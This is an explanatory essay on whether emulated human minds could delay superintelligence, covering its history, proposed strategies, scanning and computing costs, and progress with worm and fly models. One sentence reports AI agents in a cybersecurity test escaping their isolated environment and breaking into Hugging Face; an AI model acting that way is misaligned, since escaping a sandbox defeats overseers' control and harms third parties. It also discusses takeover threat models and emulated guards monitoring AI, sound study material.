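# Delaying superintelligence with emulated human minds: feasibility, and the case for and against

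## How are emulated human minds supposed to delay superintelligence?

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain into software, closely enough that the program thinks and behaves as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human, or even for a mouse. A small literature discusses what emulated people could do about superintelligent AI, and some writers think emulated people could delay it. They might do safety research at high speed, police a ban, or become the first superintelligence themselves. The prospect of emulation alone might also give people who would otherwise die a reason to accept a delay. These plans have different timing requirements, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

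### The kinds of mind in question

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made one of the earliest cases for emulation as a safety measure while working at the AI-safety nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* describes a copy so exact that it has your behaviours, your goals and, when it speaks in a simulated world, your voice. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, making one takes three steps: scanning the brain in sufficient detail, translating the scan into a working model, and running the model on powerful enough hardware. The running model is an emulated person, or upload.

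The closest thing to an emulated human mind so far is a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed it driving a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the neurons as "leaky-integrate-and-fire" units. Each one adds up the signals that reach it, loses some of the accumulated charge over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The model is not a full emulation because it lacks plasticity, the changes in synapses that let a brain learn from experience, so the fly cannot form memories. A human emulation without plasticity might stay coherent for only seconds or minutes, too short a time to work as a researcher or a guard.

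De novo AI is AI that engineers design and train from scratch, without copying any brain. Claude, a language model that Anthropic trains largely on human writing, is an example. It has learned a great deal about people in general, but it is not a copy of any particular person.

Neuromorphic AI lies between the two. It uses the brain's algorithms but doesn't reproduce any person's memories or loyalties. The start-up Flourish, founded in 2025 by former Amazon executive Rob Williams and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, is trying to build it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company runs its own neuroscience lab in the hope of finding AI models that need less than a tenth of the power. Work toward emulation could also yield partial brain emulations, which are working models of some part or function of a brain, such as an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron.

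Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. A single system could keep a firm's accounts, for example, and then learn to run its chemistry lab. Eth's 2017 paper treats de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation as three pathways to AGI, so strictly speaking an emulated person is an AGI too. But in arguments about timing, "before AGI" almost always means before somebody reaches AGI without copying a person.

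*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify because it beats people in only one domain, but a system that could out-think the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work would. The definition does not require such a mind to be built from scratch, and Bostrom lists emulation among the ways to reach superintelligence.

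### Why anyone wants a delay

As of December 2026, AI systems prove new mathematical theorems, find previously unknown security holes in software, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are far ahead of people on some tasks and well behind on others, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

Salamon and Shulman argue that a mind with goals rearranges the world to suit those goals, and a smarter mind can do so more deeply. They think most large-scale rearrangements would kill us. The range of values a mind could have is enormous, so designing a powerful AI that would keep our arrangements in place is, in Salamon's phrase, "threading a needle". There is already some small-scale evidence that AI systems pursue their objectives in ways nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment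 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Faster change makes the problem worse, and Salamon lists four reasons to expect AGI to bring faster change than earlier technologies: people can copy it across all available hardware, it can run on faster machines, copies of a single mind can coordinate more easily than strangers, and it may be able to improve its own design. The first three apply to any digital mind, including an emulated person. Much of emulation's appeal as a counterweight is that it would give at least some humans these same advantages.

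How long a delay people want depends on how likely they think disaster is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), regard it as almost certain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises their demand as a global ban, enforced by nations, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no end date, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. Others think that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium, meaning an enforced halt to developing more capable de novo AI.

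### Four routes from emulation to delay

If human researchers can design AGI, then emulated humans can design it faster, and Salamon and Shulman conclude that a world with emulated people is "not a stable state". Such a world leads either to AGI or to a lasting halt in research. Emulation can therefore provide at most an interval before one of these outcomes, and the proposals differ over who would use that interval and for what.

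In the version Salamon presented, the emulated people are researchers. One country or company leads its rivals in an arms race, reaches emulation first and has plenty of spare hardware. Its emulated staff run at up to a thousand times human speed, so a four-year lead, which Salamon says the United States had in the race for the nuclear bomb, becomes up to four thousand years of subjective time for safety work. The project can therefore do more thinking before the next step without having to postpone it. Salamon's conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, adds that psychologists already know a good deal about people, so a project could choose whom to scan, and design the institutions those people would work in, before the technology existed. This route works only if emulation comes before AGI, because the project loses its lead once a rival has AGI.

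Copied minds could instead enforce a ban. They would be useful for this because operators can save a mind at a chosen moment, test it in different ways from that same state, and then place copies in narrow roles where they know how it behaves. Salamon compared the result to the Panopticon, the prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Salamon also called the vision "sort of" dystopian and allowed that moral objections might rule it out. Large numbers of fast copies would also make it easier to monitor less humanlike AI systems. In a 2010 paper, Shulman had already described superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for shared aims.

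The plan depends on the guards being reliable. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, points out that emulations could multiply explosively and build more capable successors, so it matters greatly whether the first ones are stable and loyal. The guards must also exist before superintelligence is built. They could arrive before AGI, with the ban following, or during a moratorium that human governments have already begun and are struggling to maintain. In the second case, they could not help with the moratorium's opening months.

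A more ambitious proposal is to let an emulated person become the superintelligence. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay that opposes such research, gives perhaps the clearest statement of this hope, which is that the emulated person could raise their own intelligence by modifying themselves "and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone". As "somehow" suggests, this is an outline and not yet a plan. It is attractive because a faithful copy of a decent person would start with acceptable values, which engineers would have to put into a de novo AI.

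The essay acknowledges that self-modification could accidentally damage those values and that great power could corrupt them, but argues that the gamble is still worthwhile given the likelihood of extinction otherwise. In this plan, emulation replaces de novo AI as the path to superintelligence. Another 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, objects that if AGI already exists by the time emulation works, everyone would have to refrain from improving de novo systems that are better than emulations and easier to improve. Enhancing an emulated person therefore requires either that emulation come first or that a moratorium stop everyone else from improving de novo AI.

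The last route needs no emulated person to do anything. It starts from the cost of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might save many of those who would otherwise follow them. In the simplest of his models, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching at once then gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

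(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that a superintelligence built in haste would kill the same people it was supposed to save, and that "now or never" is a false choice. The second objection is valid against the 97% figure, which compares launching today with never launching. Bostrom's fuller models allow for waiting while safety research lowers the risk, but the best delay for people now alive is still typically less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A person with two years to live still has a strong reason to want an earlier launch.

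Emulation could raise the 40 in the formula. If people who wait can expect to live longer, they should accept less risk to avoid waiting. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, whose essay the Cryonics Society summarises, proposes preserving the brains of dying people until future medicine can revive them, and one form of revival could be emulation from a scan of the preserved brain. This route depends least on the order in which the technologies arrive, because emulation could come long after AGI, even with AGI's help. Only a preservation method that people believe in has to exist early.

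### From Hanson's essay to the debate of 2026

The economist Robin Hanson was the first to consider the order in which uploads and human-level AI might arrive, though for reasons other than delaying superintelligence. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he predicted that if people learned to upload themselves before anyone could make human-level AI, there would be a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads. Copying would be fast and cheap, wages would fall, total wealth would rise, and Darwinian selection would again shape human values.

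In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which turned a speculative idea into a list of technical requirements and described the levels of detail at which one might have to model a brain. People were making the safety argument soon afterwards. According to Salamon, an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit found that the vast majority expected emulation to allow a safer route to AGI. The participants were enthusiasts, so the poll is evidence only that the idea was popular among them.

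Salamon gave the talk with the four-thousand-year example at the AGI-11 conference in 2011 (MIRI, 2014), and MIRI later released the transcript. The talk was tentative. Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to many more readers in 2014. It estimated that the necessary technologies would arrive very roughly around mid-century, and it weighed the strategic arguments for and against emulation. *Whole brain emulation*, a 2022 profile by Benjamin Hilton for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts that discussion. The arguments in favour are that people might understand emulated minds better than other AI, that those minds might keep human motives, and that success with simple animals would give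 some warning before human emulation arrived. One argument against is that the research might produce neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considered less safe than other kinds. Another is that emulation might not remove the danger of de novo AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one.

Interest revived in the 2020s. The Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a session on emulation and AI strategy. At a Foresight workshop the researcher known as davidad also presented a plan for a crash programme of uploading, which Sandberg and others then took apart in a written dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*

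The two essays of 2026 are more sceptical. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that although a finished human emulation would be very helpful, partial results would contribute to AI development long before anyone finished one. In the discussion that followed, one commenter agreed about projects that aim at full emulation but defended mapping the brain's wiring. The commenter suggested that the deeper disagreement was over whether to delay AGI as long as possible or to prepare for it by solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, with human emulation decades away unless AGI speeds it up. On that view, Salamon's question of how to make emulation come first no longer applies, and the case for emulation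 depends on a moratorium that lasts long enough for somebody to build it.

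## What would it take to emulate a particular person?

To copy a particular person, the scan has to record how that person's neurons connect and how strong each connection is. Producing behaviour from the scan also requires a functional model, the set of rules for how a neuron responds to its inputs and changes over time. The scan supplies the details specific to the person, which the rules alone don't contain. The computer then has to apply the rules to every neuron and synapse, fast enough to be useful.

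*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of all three. It distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original brain. The difference matters for the plans to delay superintelligence because an emulated researcher or guard would spend most of its time in untested situations, where a model that matched the person only on the tests might go wrong.

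### Scanning the brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but the number of synapses is less certain. The calculations below use 170 trillion, a common working figure, but Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain and 164 trillion for the neocortex alone. The true figure could be several times higher, which would raise the memory and computing estimates.

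Mapping which neurons connect requires microscope images sharp enough to trace axons, the output fibres of neurons, and to show the gap between the two sides of a synapse. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap is 20 to 30 nanometres across. The images therefore need a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres throughout the brain.

No known method can scan a living person's brain in enough detail to show its synapses. Light scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep, and functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. X-rays go deeper. An Asia-Pacific consortium called SYNAPSE has imaged tissue at a cubic millimetre per minute, and at that speed a whole human brain would take a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, far too coarse for synapses, and sharper X-ray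 methods have worked only on tiny samples. For now, a synapse-level scan requires fixing the brain with chemicals, removing it and cutting it up, so the person must already be dead or must die in the process.

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all the existing wiring maps. The microscope sweeps electron beams over very thin slices, or over the exposed face of a block that a blade or ion beam shaves down layer by layer. The fastest machines use 91 beams at once. Allowing for downtime, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one machine can record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels if each is a cube 10 nanometres wide, so at the faster rate one microscope would need

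1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 years.

Scanning is easy to divide among microscopes, so 19,000 of them could scan a human brain in ten years. Even a mouse brain would take twenty microscopes about four years, and nobody has scanned one this way yet.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can see the detail. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, anchored the proteins of mouse brain tissue to a gel that swells in water. They then added a stabilising gel and another swelling gel, and the tissue grew about sixteenfold in every direction. After staining all the protein, they could resolve details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth with a standard microscope. They imaged 0.95 million cubic micrometres of cortex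 in 6.5 hours. One microscope running all year at that pace would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take it

1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 1.3 mm³ per year ≈ 900,000 years.

Much of this slowness comes from the microscope. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, collect voxels 56 times faster, though not yet at the resolution tracing needs. Combining their speed with this tissue preparation would reduce the total to 900,000 ÷ 56, or about 16,000 microscope-years.

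The comparison with electron microscopy is not quite fair, because Tavakoli and colleagues used voxels about two and a half times larger. The table adjusts for this difference.

| Method | Voxels per second | Voxel size (nm) | Microscope-years per human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 200 million | 10 × 10 × 10 | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, larger voxels | 200 million | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 78,000 |
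| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 17 million | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, faster optics (hypothetical) | 950 million | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 16,000 |

Electron microscopy is therefore about twelve times faster per machine today, but expansion microscopy is more promising because its machines are much cheaper. An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each one lasted five years, scanning a human brain would wear out 38,000 of them, at a total cost of $38 billion to $760 billion. At the hourly running costs that Zanichelli and colleagues report, $1,000 to $5,000 per machine, the total would exceed $1.6 trillion, so the lower totals are possible only if a very large facility could run its machines far more cheaply than laboratories do now. The light-sheet microscopes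 used for expansion microscopy cost roughly $175,000 to $250,000 each. Sixteen thousand of them, enough to scan a brain in a year, would cost between $2.8 billion and $4 billion.

The staff would also have to handle almost 5,000 litres of gel, because sixteenfold expansion in each direction multiplies the volume of a 1.2-litre brain by 4,096. If technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes and spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours on each, the work would take 1.8 to 3 million hours, or a year's labour for 1,000 to 2,000 people. This estimate may be optimistic, because expansion protocols typically start from sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick. Unless someone learns to expand thicker pieces reliably, there will be many more pieces to process.

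### From images to a wiring diagram

At two bytes per voxel, the 10-nanometre scan would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, roughly 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold without harming later reconstruction. That would leave about 19 exabytes, which the largest data-centre operators could store. An emulation needs far less information. If 100 bits are enough to record a synapse's partners, strength, type and position, 170 trillion synapses take up about two petabytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the raw images.

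Turning the images into those two petabytes requires tracing every neuron. Software does most of the tracing, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two that never touched. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart, and one mistaken join attaches everything beyond it to the wrong cell. People must then find and correct the errors. In the largest sample of human brain mapped this way, about a cubic millimetre, expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

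This part of the job is quickly getting easier. An AI system called PATHFINDER raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images of brain tissue. If the gain carried over to a human brain, the 300 billion hours would shrink to about 3.6 billion, which is still a year's work for nearly two million people. A human scan therefore depends on further automation. A short summary of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost of reconstructing a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a human wiring diagram would cost $86 billion, close to the summary's budget of $100 billion.

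Some tracing errors will remain. To measure how many, Tavakoli and colleagues used mice in which a few neurons also carried a fluorescent label. Two people traced those neurons without seeing the label and compared their results, which were then checked against it. They followed 36 of 37 stretches of axon correctly, or 1.1 errors per millimetre. They found 259 of 289 spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron's input branches where most excitatory synapses sit. An emulation that lost a tenth of its spines would lack a great many of the person's connections, and nobody knows how many it could lose and still be that person.

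Molecular barcodes could make tracing errors less damaging. Engineered viruses would cause each neuron to produce its own combination of marker proteins, so software could match two fragments of a cell even if the tissue between them was missing. So far, the virus that spreads best from the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. The person would also have to receive the viruses while still alive, so barcoding could not help with brains already preserved.

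Even a perfect wiring diagram doesn't fully show how each synapse behaves. Electron microscopy shows shapes, but two synapses that look the same can carry different receptor proteins and respond differently to the same signal. Shape does give some clues, since larger synapses in the mouse cortex, for example, are reliably stronger. Expansion microscopy can also show chosen proteins, using antibodies that make them light up. Tavakoli and colleagues used these antibodies to mark both sides of a synapse, then trained software to predict the locations of two of the proteins from the structural image alone. Current methods can label about twenty proteins, so if an emulation needed hundreds, it would take many more rounds of staining and imaging.

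Researchers also disagree about which other features matter. Candidates include the direct electrical links between neurons, the supporting cells called glia, and the hormones and signalling molecules that drift through the tissue. If researchers discovered after the scan that they had needed data on another protein, they would no longer have the brain to rescan. The sensible precaution is to run the whole process on animals first.

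### The rules that neurons follow

The best-understood part of the functional model is fast signalling, meaning what a neuron does over milliseconds to seconds. The simplest useful model is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, the type used in Eon's fly. A more realistic model dates from 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how sodium and potassium currents produce a nerve impulse in the squid's giant axon. Modellers can also divide a neuron into several connected compartments, so that its branches do some computing of their own. Each step up in realism requires more computation. An integrate-and-fire neuron can take only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, while a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron can take more than a thousand.

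The equations have held up for decades, but their settings are much harder to find. Each neuron has its own mix of ion channels and thresholds, and quite different settings can produce the same firing pattern, so a model can match a recording for the wrong reasons. Recording more neurons would narrow the choice, but in people, surgeons using the best probes have recorded only about a hundred at once, for ten to twenty minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then using that knowledge to infer the settings of a scanned mammalian brain from its anatomy and molecules. They regard this as unsolved, so researchers cannot yet model even fast signalling well enough for a human emulation.

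Plasticity is harder. Some of it is brief: a synapse that has just fired several times may weaken as it runs low on neurotransmitter, and then recover within seconds. Existing models handle this well. Learning depends on changes that last. Over minutes to hours synapses become stronger or weaker, and over days to weeks new ones form and old ones disappear. A widely used rule for the lasting changes depends on timing. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse weakens:

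Δ*w* = *A* e^(−*t*/*τ*) when the sender fires first, and Δ*w* = −*B* e^(−*t*/*τ*) when it fires second.

Here *w* is the strength of the synapse, *t* is the time between the two impulses, *τ* is a few tens of milliseconds, and *A* and *B* set the size of the change. The rule fits simple laboratory experiments but fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Later versions track calcium inside the synapse and do better. No one knows whether any of them would hold through an ordinary day of work, stress and sleep.

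If an emulation leaves these rules out, every *w* keeps the value it had in the scan. The emulated person could still recall old memories, because the scanned synapses store them. But they would forget a new colleague's name once the neural activity it set off died down, because the synapses could not change to store it. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity out of both their computing scenarios. Their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), does not list plasticity among the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The first program to meet those requirements could therefore be useless for any plan that relies on emulated workers.

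Better scans won't supply the missing rules of plasticity, because these rules relate a synapse's earlier state and its activity to its later state, and a destructive scan captures only one moment. Scanning a second brain doesn't show the first brain's later state, because the second had different wiring and a different history. Researchers would need to watch individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, at a resolution that so far requires killing the tissue.

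Researchers might try to infer the synaptic rules from coarse measurements of living brains, such as functional MRI. This is the least promising approach, because many different rules would produce the same average across hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Experiments on cultured neurons are more direct. Technicians would grow human neurons from stem cells, wait one to three months for them to mature, stimulate them in a known way, and then fix and stain them to see what had changed. Each trial would cost perhaps $30 to $100 and would reveal one end state. A million trials would cost up to about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost several billion dollars, as much as the cheapest version of the scan. A million might be enough if all neurons of a given type follow the same rule, but even a hundred million might not be if the rule also varies with neighbouring cells, hormones and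 recent history. Cultured neurons may also behave differently from neurons in a living brain.

The other option is to calculate the rules from chemistry by simulating the molecules inside a synapse. In one benchmark, simulating ten seconds in a single spine, with only one signalling pathway, took about 2,400 processor-core-hours. Lasting plasticity takes minutes to hours and involves many pathways, which multiplies the computation by between a thousand and a hundred thousand. On graphics chips, one run might cost $20,000 to $2 million. A run shows every molecule at every step, so it is worth more than a laboratory trial, but at these prices laboratory trials are still better value. Better algorithms could reverse that, and capable AI could help to write them.

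With either method, much of the expense might be needed only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring, one set of rules could work for everyone, with adjustments for each person's inherited protein variants. This is plausible but untested, and small errors in the rules could change how an emulated person learns and feels.

The model also needs a body to move and surroundings to sense. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in their 2008 roadmap that brains deteriorate when cut off from sensation, that practised movements are specific to one body, and that hormones constantly influence mood and drives. But people who lose limbs, eyes or organs remain recognisably themselves. A researcher who works at a virtual desk could probably make do with a roughly simulated body, if the emulation were plastic enough to adapt to it. The body's chemistry would be harder to leave out, because stress and sleep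 directly affect learning.

### Running an emulated person

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better brain models. Hardware still determines how many emulated people there could be and how fast they could think. The computing power each emulation requires depends on how detailed it must be, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

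A middling case gives a usable reference point. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a scenario in which each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, synapses have short-term plasticity, and the program updates everything each tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times per second. An update takes about 8 operations for a synapse and 345 for a neuron. At human speed this comes to

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second;

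neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The total is still about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, because synapses account for 98% of it. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar total, about 10¹⁹, and put memory at one to three petabytes.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip widely used by AI companies, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second, so emulating one person at human speed would take around 209,000 of them. The H100 is much faster at the dense matrix arithmetic behind language models, and Zanichelli and colleagues use that higher speed when they compare the human brain with xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s. An emulation cannot reach that speed because the brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. At the ordinary rate, Colossus would run one person at about half human speed.

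Moving the data is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. At 16 bytes per synapse, the program would have to read 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times per second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading the data fast enough would take about nine million chips.

Most of this effort is wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times per second and almost every update is made when nothing has happened. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when an impulse arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the previous impulse. If neurons fire once per second on average, the work per synapse falls about 800-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the total to drop by several orders of magnitude even in this detailed scenario. That seems too optimistic, because the neurons' own compartments still need constant updating, so the total cannot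 fall below 3 × 10¹⁷, a saving of at most about 47-fold. Graphics chips also handle scattered memory poorly, which would reduce the saving.

After that saving, the limit is the memory needed to hold all the synapses at once. The 2026 essay that forecasts AGI within twenty years estimates that one emulated person would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central estimate of 20,000. It puts the memory for synapses at three to five petabytes once long-term plasticity is included. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so that much memory would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which is mostly above the essay's range. The lower figures depend on storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses (pruning).

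| What the program stores | Memory | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses with plasticity, full precision | 5 PB | 62,500 | 17,400 |
| The same, at lower precision | 3.5 PB | 43,800 | 12,200 |
| Lower precision, moderate pruning | 2 PB | 25,000 | 6,900 |
| Lower precision, heavy pruning | 1 PB | 12,500 | 3,500 |

The essay's range corresponds to the bottom three rows, rounded down. Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed brain model, and a person's weak synapses may store some memories, so 40,000 H100s is a safer figure than 20,000. Fewer chips would be needed with newer models. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 12,000 of them could hold an unpruned brain. They would also cost less in total if each rented for less than 3.6 times the price of an H100.

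An emulation can run faster than a human only if its chips compute each 100-microsecond step of brain activity in less than 100 microseconds. With 20,000 H100s, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step for their compartments alone, which limits the emulation to about nine times human speed. Allowing for synapses and communication between chips, five times is a reasonable upper estimate. More chips would reduce the computing time but cost more. At a thousand times human speed, the figure in Salamon's talk, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. The software might not need to exchange signals at every step, because real nerve impulses take time to arrive, but a thousandfold speed-up would still need different hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

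The largest simulations so far run far below these speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one in which Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, running 65 to about 119 times slower than real time. The model's wiring was based on brain-imaging statistics, so it did not emulate any particular person. It does show that a network with as many neurons as a human brain can run, but reaching five times human speed would require software several hundred times faster.

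At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million to run continuously for a year. Without pruning, the hourly cost is closer to $90,000. A skilled professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, so an emulated person running at human speed costs about 200 times as much. At five times human speed, the same $40,000 buys five hours of thought, and the emulated person costs about 40 times as much per hour of thought. The supply of chips would also limit how many people could be emulated. If the world had 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, all of them could run about 2,000 emulated people, and 1% of them could run 20.

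These figures leave out the computing needed to fit the model to the scan, for which Zanichelli and colleagues could find no reliable estimate. The computing needed to run the emulation might also fall a great deal. An engineer could train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a technique called distillation, and perhaps get closer to the 10¹⁵ end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range. Copying a few seconds of someone's behaviour looks feasible, but copying how their beliefs develop over a year could mean first running the full emulation for a year, and nobody knows how much of the person the smaller network would preserve.

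### Copying a person without scanning the brain

Since the scan is fatal and costs billions, some proposals would avoid it. The cheapest is to train a language model on everything a person has written or said. Zanichelli and colleagues use a diary as their example and classify the result as a simulation. At a generous ten bits per word, ten million words contain 10⁸ bits, compared with about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ for the person's synapses. This gap overstates the difficulty, because people have a great deal in common and a model trained on human writing already has much of what they share. However, a diary cannot supply anything the person never expressed.

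Brain recordings might fill in some of this. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of activity from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, recorded while the animals watched films. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films. Its central part also worked for new mice, with only the input and output stages retrained for each one. A general model of the human brain might likewise need only a modest amount of data to fit a new person. But the mouse model covers only one part of vision, and human recordings are far sparser. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes for a brain of 86 billion neurons.

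A project could also build a typical human brain from averages over many people and train it like a child. That might produce a capable mind, but it would be neuromorphic AI, without any particular person's memories or record of good conduct. Plans that depend on copying a trusted individual need the details that averages leave out. A model trained on a person's diary would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, whereas a faithful emulation would either remember the event or say that it could not.

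## Could emulation arrive before superintelligence?

Emulation probably won't arrive before superintelligence unless something else slows AI first. The largest brain fully mapped so far is a fruit fly's, and no program reproduces everything that even a worm's 302 neurons do. An optimistic forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s. AI might bring that date forward by decades, but an AI that could do so would be about as capable as the systems that advocates of emulation want emulated people to delay.

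### From worms to people

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most complete running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Whole worm that moves but cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Whole brain of simplified neurons, with a few behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Proofreading unfinished | Basic whole-brain models |
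| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 mm³, proofreading unfinished | 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 mm³ | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is the most advanced simulation of a whole roundworm. It links a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body in fluid, and in tests the body zigzagged towards food as a real worm does. BAAIWorm cannot learn, because the strengths of its synapses are fixed, and it represents worms in general rather than any particular worm.

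Sceptics point out that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still cannot emulate it faithfully. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, attributes this to a shortage of data about what the neurons do. A worm's head is about 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, so microscopes struggle to follow it. The best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that is free to crawl. This explains the failure but offers little reassurance about emulating people, because Schons also expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for now. Modellers will therefore have to infer much of the activity from structure and molecules, which nobody has yet done successfully for the worm.

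Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 a Berkeley group built a model from the complete map of a female fly's brain. When they sent an artificial sugar signal to the model's taste neurons, the resulting firing roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming. However, Schons notes that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering with the feeding response.

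Eon's fly of March 2026 gives that model a virtual body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. When the body touches virtual sugar or dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads, and the software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, including two that control turning and one that controls forward speed. The body moves its 87 joints in response, which changes what it senses next.

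A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, but Eon's team used only a few signals and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. Separate controllers that had already learned to imitate walking flies produce the leg movements. Eon compares the arrangement to driving a car in which the brain model works the steering wheel and pedals, but nobody has simulated the engine. Visual signals reach the brain model but hardly affect the simulated fly's behavior, and the fly cannot yet flee from an approaching shadow.

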